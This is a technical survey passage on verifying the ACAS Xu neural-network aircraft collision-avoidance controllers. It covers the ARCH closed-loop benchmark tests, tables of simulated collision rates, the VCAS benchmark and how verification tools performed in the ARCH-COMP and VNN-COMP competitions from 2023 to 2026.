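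Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that network approximations cannot be certified for use on aircraft unless they can be exhaustively verified to be safe. By that standard, a single real counterexample is enough to disqualify these networks. In three of the four encounters, the intruder flies at about the speed of sound or faster, and the speeds with a safety proof, 592 to 711 knots, are above those at which airliners normally cruise, so one could object that the speeds are unrealistic. That objection does not apply to the slow-intruder case, where the ownship flies at 66 knots and the intruder at 231.

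## The ARCH closed-loop benchmark (2023–2026)

The closed-loop studies up to 2022 used different starting states, speeds and control periods, so their methods are hard to compare. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak proposed a common set of problems for the original networks. They did so at ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), a yearly workshop. A hybrid system, such as an aircraft following ACAS Xu, combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

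ARCH also holds a yearly competition for verification tools. The category for neural network controllers began in 2019, when three tools attempted five benchmarks and verified fewer than two each on average (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum, and a benchmark proposed at the workshop is not automatically included. Since 2023, all the tools have run on the same server. The organisers publish results and times but do not rank the tools.

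### The eight tests

In every test, the ownship starts at the origin and flies north. The intruder starts between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away, just outside the networks' range, and flies straight. The benchmark assumes that sensors are perfect and that the ownship follows each advisory immediately. The system is unsafe if an NMAC can occur.

The tests differ in which variables can take any value in their range. The fixed values below are the ones Sheikhi and Bak used in their simulations.

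| Test | Intruder's position | Intruder's heading (rad) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Ownship's speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | free | 3.93 | 1,018.6 | 110.5 |
| T2 | 62,053 ft away | 1.11 | free | free |
| T3 | 62,137 ft away | free | 695.1 | 109.1 |
| T4 | free | free | 1,194.0 | 133.2 |
| T5 | free | 4.29 | free | 113.3 |
| T6 | 62,559 ft away | free | free | free |
| T7 | free | 4.98 | free | free |
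| T8 | free | free | free | free |

The starting distances span 2,400 ft, the distance two aircraft can close in one second at their highest speeds, so an intruder coming from further away cannot cross this ring between two control cycles. T8 therefore covers every encounter in which both aircraft fly straight until the intruder comes into range. Bak and Tran's search addressed the same problem, except that T8 uses the networks without rounding. Sheikhi and Bak considered T8 out of reach for the tools of 2023 and intended the other tests as steps towards it.

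The paper alone is not enough to reproduce the tests. For T2, T3 and T6, it gives the intruder's distance but not its bearing, and three of the fixed headings lie outside the stated range of $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The bearing formula also lacks the factor of 2 before the arctangent, so it would place an intruder due north at 45 degrees instead of 90. Sheikhi and Bak published their simulation code, which should settle these points.

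### Harder variants

Sheikhi and Bak offer a second aircraft model, a simulated F-16, as an alternative to the Dubins aircraft. Each F-16 has 16 state variables, which include its orientation, its rotation rates, the lag of its engine and the internal states of its low-level controllers. It cannot start turning instantly, because it has to bank first. A level turn at speed $v$ and turn rate $\omega$ needs a bank angle $\phi$ with

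$$\tan\phi = \frac{v\,\omega}{g},$$

which is about 39 degrees for a strong turn at 500 ft/s. The equations of motion are nonlinear, so the exact linear step that Bak and Tran used is not available.

The published simulations all use the Dubins model. T1, T3, T4 and T5 fix the ownship's speed at 65 to 79 knots, which is too slow for an F-16 to stay in the air.

Other variants relax the ideal conditions:

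- The measured position of each aircraft may be off by 100 ft.
- A weak turn may be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, and a strong turn from 2.8 to 3.2.
- Each command may take effect up to 0.25 seconds late.
- The aircraft may change speed by up to 5 ft/s every second.
- The intruder may turn, either at a constant rate or with a new choice every second.

These errors are moderate. The quarter-second delay is a twelfth of the one Julian and Kochenderfer studied in VerticalCAS, and their retrained HorizontalCAS networks withstood the same turn-rate margin of 0.2 degrees per second. But the delay still leaves the ownship's heading uncertain by up to 0.75 degrees each time it goes from straight flight into a strong turn, and this uncertainty can build up over an encounter.

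Sheikhi and Bak point out that the system is clearly unsafe if a faster intruder deliberately steers towards the ownship, but its safety against a slower intruder is less obvious.

### Collision rates in simulation

Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations of each test. They label the collision rates as percentages in the column headings but as collisions per million runs in the captions. Only percentages make sense, because the rate for T8 is 0.0008 and a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision. As a percentage, that rate is eight collisions. The table below converts all the rates to collisions per million runs.

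| Test | Straight intruder, $\tau=0$ | Straight intruder, $\tau>25$ s | Intruder in strong left turn | Weak left | Weak right | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2,333 | 0 | 3,685 | 10,607 | 0 | 5,135 |
| T2 | 5,963 | 0 | 5,203 | 1,924 | 2,210 | 9,920 |
| T3 | 2,258 | 0 | 21,898 | 5,347 | 4,785 | 18,466 |
| T4 | 687 | 3 | 2,125 | 4,414 | 2,794 | 1,725 |
| T5 | 258 | 5 | 2,597 | 1,038 | 1,404 | 1,357 |
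| T6 | 22 | 0 | 1,680 | 1,067 | 1,064 | 1,333 |
| T7 | 4 | 0 | 766 | 940 | 764 | 0.9 |
| T8 | 8 | 0 | 411 | 583 | 599 | 450 |

The last four columns are for $\tau = 0$. The 0.9 in the T7 row must be a mistake in the paper, since it is not a whole number of collisions and is hundreds of times lower than the other three rates in that row.

The rate for T8 agrees with Bak and Tran's simulations, which gave about 11 collisions per million in level flight. With so few collisions, chance could easily explain the difference between 8 and 11.

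The rates for T1 to T5 are much higher, probably because Sheikhi and Bak chose fixed values close to known collisions. All four fixed ownship speeds are near the low end of the range, where Bak and Tran had found most of their collisions. In T1 the networks hardly seem to help. With them in control, 2,333 runs per million ended in an NMAC. If neither aircraft turned and the starting positions were spread evenly around the ring, the number would be between 1,800 and 2,600, depending on how often the simulation checks the distance.

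In T8, an intruder that turns steadily is 50 to 75 times as likely to collide with the ownship as one that flies straight. The networks may perform poorly against an intruder that keeps changing its heading. An intruder in a strong turn also completes a circle every two minutes, so it may get several chances to hit the ownship. Collision rates without the networks would help to separate these explanations, but Sheikhi and Bak do not give them. In T1, by contrast, a weak right turn by the intruder eliminates the collisions.

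### What a tool could still prove

All eight tests had collisions at $\tau = 0$, so no sound tool can prove any of them safe with the published values. A tool can only find a counterexample or prove safety for a smaller set of starting states.

Counterexamples at $\tau = 0$ are easy to find. Sheikhi and Bak describe all their properties as difficult to falsify with random simulation, but T2 had a collision about once in 170 runs. Even for T8, about 375,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one collision. Their description fits the cases with $\tau > 25$ much better. At the collision rate Bak and Tran found with $\tau$ falling, a 95 per cent chance would take about 64 million runs. A search could instead try to reduce the closest distance between the aircraft step by step, but this distance can jump wherever a small change in the starting state leads to a different advisory.

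Rare collisions also make proofs difficult. In T1, the colliding positions cover about 900 ft of a circle nearly 390,000 ft around. A tool would have to exclude them and prove the rest safe. Just outside the colliding region, the aircraft miss each other by barely more than 500 ft, so even a slight over-approximation includes an NMAC. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces narrows this undecided strip but does not remove it. A reasonable score for T1 would therefore be the percentage of starting states proved safe, as in the analysis by Clavière and colleagues.

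T1 might be manageable if its size were the only difficulty. Its ring covers about 934 million square feet, about 230 times the area that nnenum analysed in each of the ten 2021 scenarios. At the same speed per square foot, nnenum would need about 11 hours. It would probably take longer, because the aircraft in those scenarios stayed far apart and the controller ran only every two seconds.

For $\tau > 25$, some complete proofs may still be possible. T4 and T5 had a few collisions. T8 had none in a million runs, but it is also unsafe because it includes all the starting states of T4 and T5. The other five tests had no collisions. A million runs without a collision give only 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below about three in a million, so a proof would provide much stronger assurance.

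### VCAS, the aircraft benchmark in the competition

The neural network category did not adopt Sheikhi and Bak's benchmark in any edition from 2023 to 2026. The 2023 edition reused the ten benchmarks of 2022. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists 12, with the addition of a robot that drives around an obstacle and a pole balanced on a cart. The 2025 and 2026 editions kept the same 12. The competition reports do not explain why the ACAS Xu tests are missing. Tests with known collisions might suit ARCH's separate falsification category, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers.

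The neural network category includes an aircraft benchmark, VCAS, which uses small VerticalCAS networks. It is nearly the same problem that Akintunde and colleagues analysed in 2020, with the intruder starting just below a descending ownship. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart in altitude at each of the next ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

Many tools cannot analyze all the pilot's possible choices, so the rules allow them to use a single acceleration each second. This is either the middle value or the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder. Combining these two options with four initial descent rates gives eight instances.

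| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe |

All the tools that decided an instance agreed on the answer. Their times hardly changed between editions:

| Tool | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | all eight, up to 0.4 s each | all eight, up to 0.2 s | all eight, up to 0.2 s |
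| CROWN-Reach | did not enter | all eight, up to 0.3 s | all eight, up to 0.4 s |
| JuliaReach | simulations only | four with middle acceleration, up to 0.02 s | the same four, up to 0.02 s |
| NNV | all eight, about 3 s on average | all eight, 3 to 5 s | did not enter |
| immrax | did not enter | no VCAS result | no VCAS result |

As in the analysis by Akintunde and colleagues, none of the "unsafe" results is an NMAC. The "safe" results do not rule out violations under other choices of acceleration. There are up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of choices, and each instance follows only one rule for choosing. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in one second is not necessarily the worst over ten seconds, since a different choice might lead to a worse advisory later. A violation under either rule also violates the full requirement, so only the slowest descent could still satisfy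 it. For that case, the proof by Akintunde and colleagues covers only six seconds.

The benchmark's printed description contains the same two mistakes from 2023 to 2026. It gives the advised climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, and its equation for $\tau$ makes $\tau$ increase, although the text correctly describes it as decreasing by one each second.

### How the tools handle switching

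VCAS tests whether a tool can switch between networks, as ACAS Xu requires. Its starting sets are so small that it hardly tests the branching between advisories.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that neither JuliaReach nor CORA natively supports multiple controllers in discrete time. The developers of both tools wrote special code for VCAS. CROWN-Reach computes bounds on the network's outputs and checks that only one advisory can have the best score anywhere in the set. This check is enough for VCAS, but in T1 the starting positions form a ring around the ownship, and no single advisory is likely to suit them all. A tool would have to split the ring into many pieces and keep splitting them as the encounter develops.

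immrax assumes that the network acts continuously instead of once per control period. This changes the system, and can change the answer. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other tools proved that the controller meets its specification. A continuous version of ACAS Xu could change its advisory at any instant, so a proof for it would not apply to the controller that runs once a second.

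### The 2025 and 2026 editions

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools that took part in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. All except NNV returned in 2026. NNV had analysed the original ACAS Xu networks in the ten scenarios of 2021.

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, eight of them from VCAS. The table shows how many instances each tool proved or refuted for the full starting set.

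| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 21 | 21 |
| CORA | 20 | 20 |
| JuliaReach | 15 | 15 |
| NNV | 15 | did not enter |
| immrax (continuous control) | 6 | 6 |

The main change in 2026 was greater speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote part of its code, which cut the time for one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14. Times still vary widely between tools and problems. A quadrotor benchmark took CORA 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes, while every tool that attempted VCAS took less than half a second. In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner judged the results of all four tools repeatable.

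Two benchmarks, a spacecraft docking problem with a nonlinear safety condition and the pole on a cart, remain unsolved for their full starting sets. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second test. CORA succeeded on the cart problem only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the over-approximation grows because the control steps are so frequent. ACAS Xu encounters have fewer steps, typically between 25 and 130, but branching adds to the difficulty.

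Network size is unlikely to be the main obstacle for ACAS Xu. The competition's controllers have up to five hidden layers and up to a thousand neurons, while each ACAS Xu network has six layers and 300 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, richer aircraft or vehicle dynamics, or more challenging specifications. The F-16 version of Sheikhi and Bak's tests would provide richer dynamics.

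### The open-loop competition

Verification of a single ACAS Xu network is much better established. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for open-loop properties. Its ACAS Xu problems still cover only the properties from 2017. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, so each of the 186 instances has a limit of 116 seconds.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark, including ACAS Xu. CROWN-Reach builds on the same methods, and CORA competes in both competitions. Their developers therefore already have much of what they would need to analyse the individual networks in T1 to T8, but not what they would need to analyse the switching between them.

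Switching between networks also causes difficulty in the open-loop competition. One of its benchmarks comes from a database system in which the output of one network selects the next network to run. Verifiers do not handle this selection well, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the whole structure. Replacing the 45 ACAS Xu networks in the same way would produce a different controller, and a proof about it would not apply to the original networks.

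A new format for specifying problems, VNN-LIB 2.0, may narrow the gap between the two competitions. Unlike the old format, it can describe a property that involves several networks or several runs of the same network. It also allows nonlinear operations. In principle, one could therefore write a few seconds of an ACAS Xu encounter as a single problem, with one network run for each second. The closed-loop competition has no comparable standard and still distributes its specifications as plain text.
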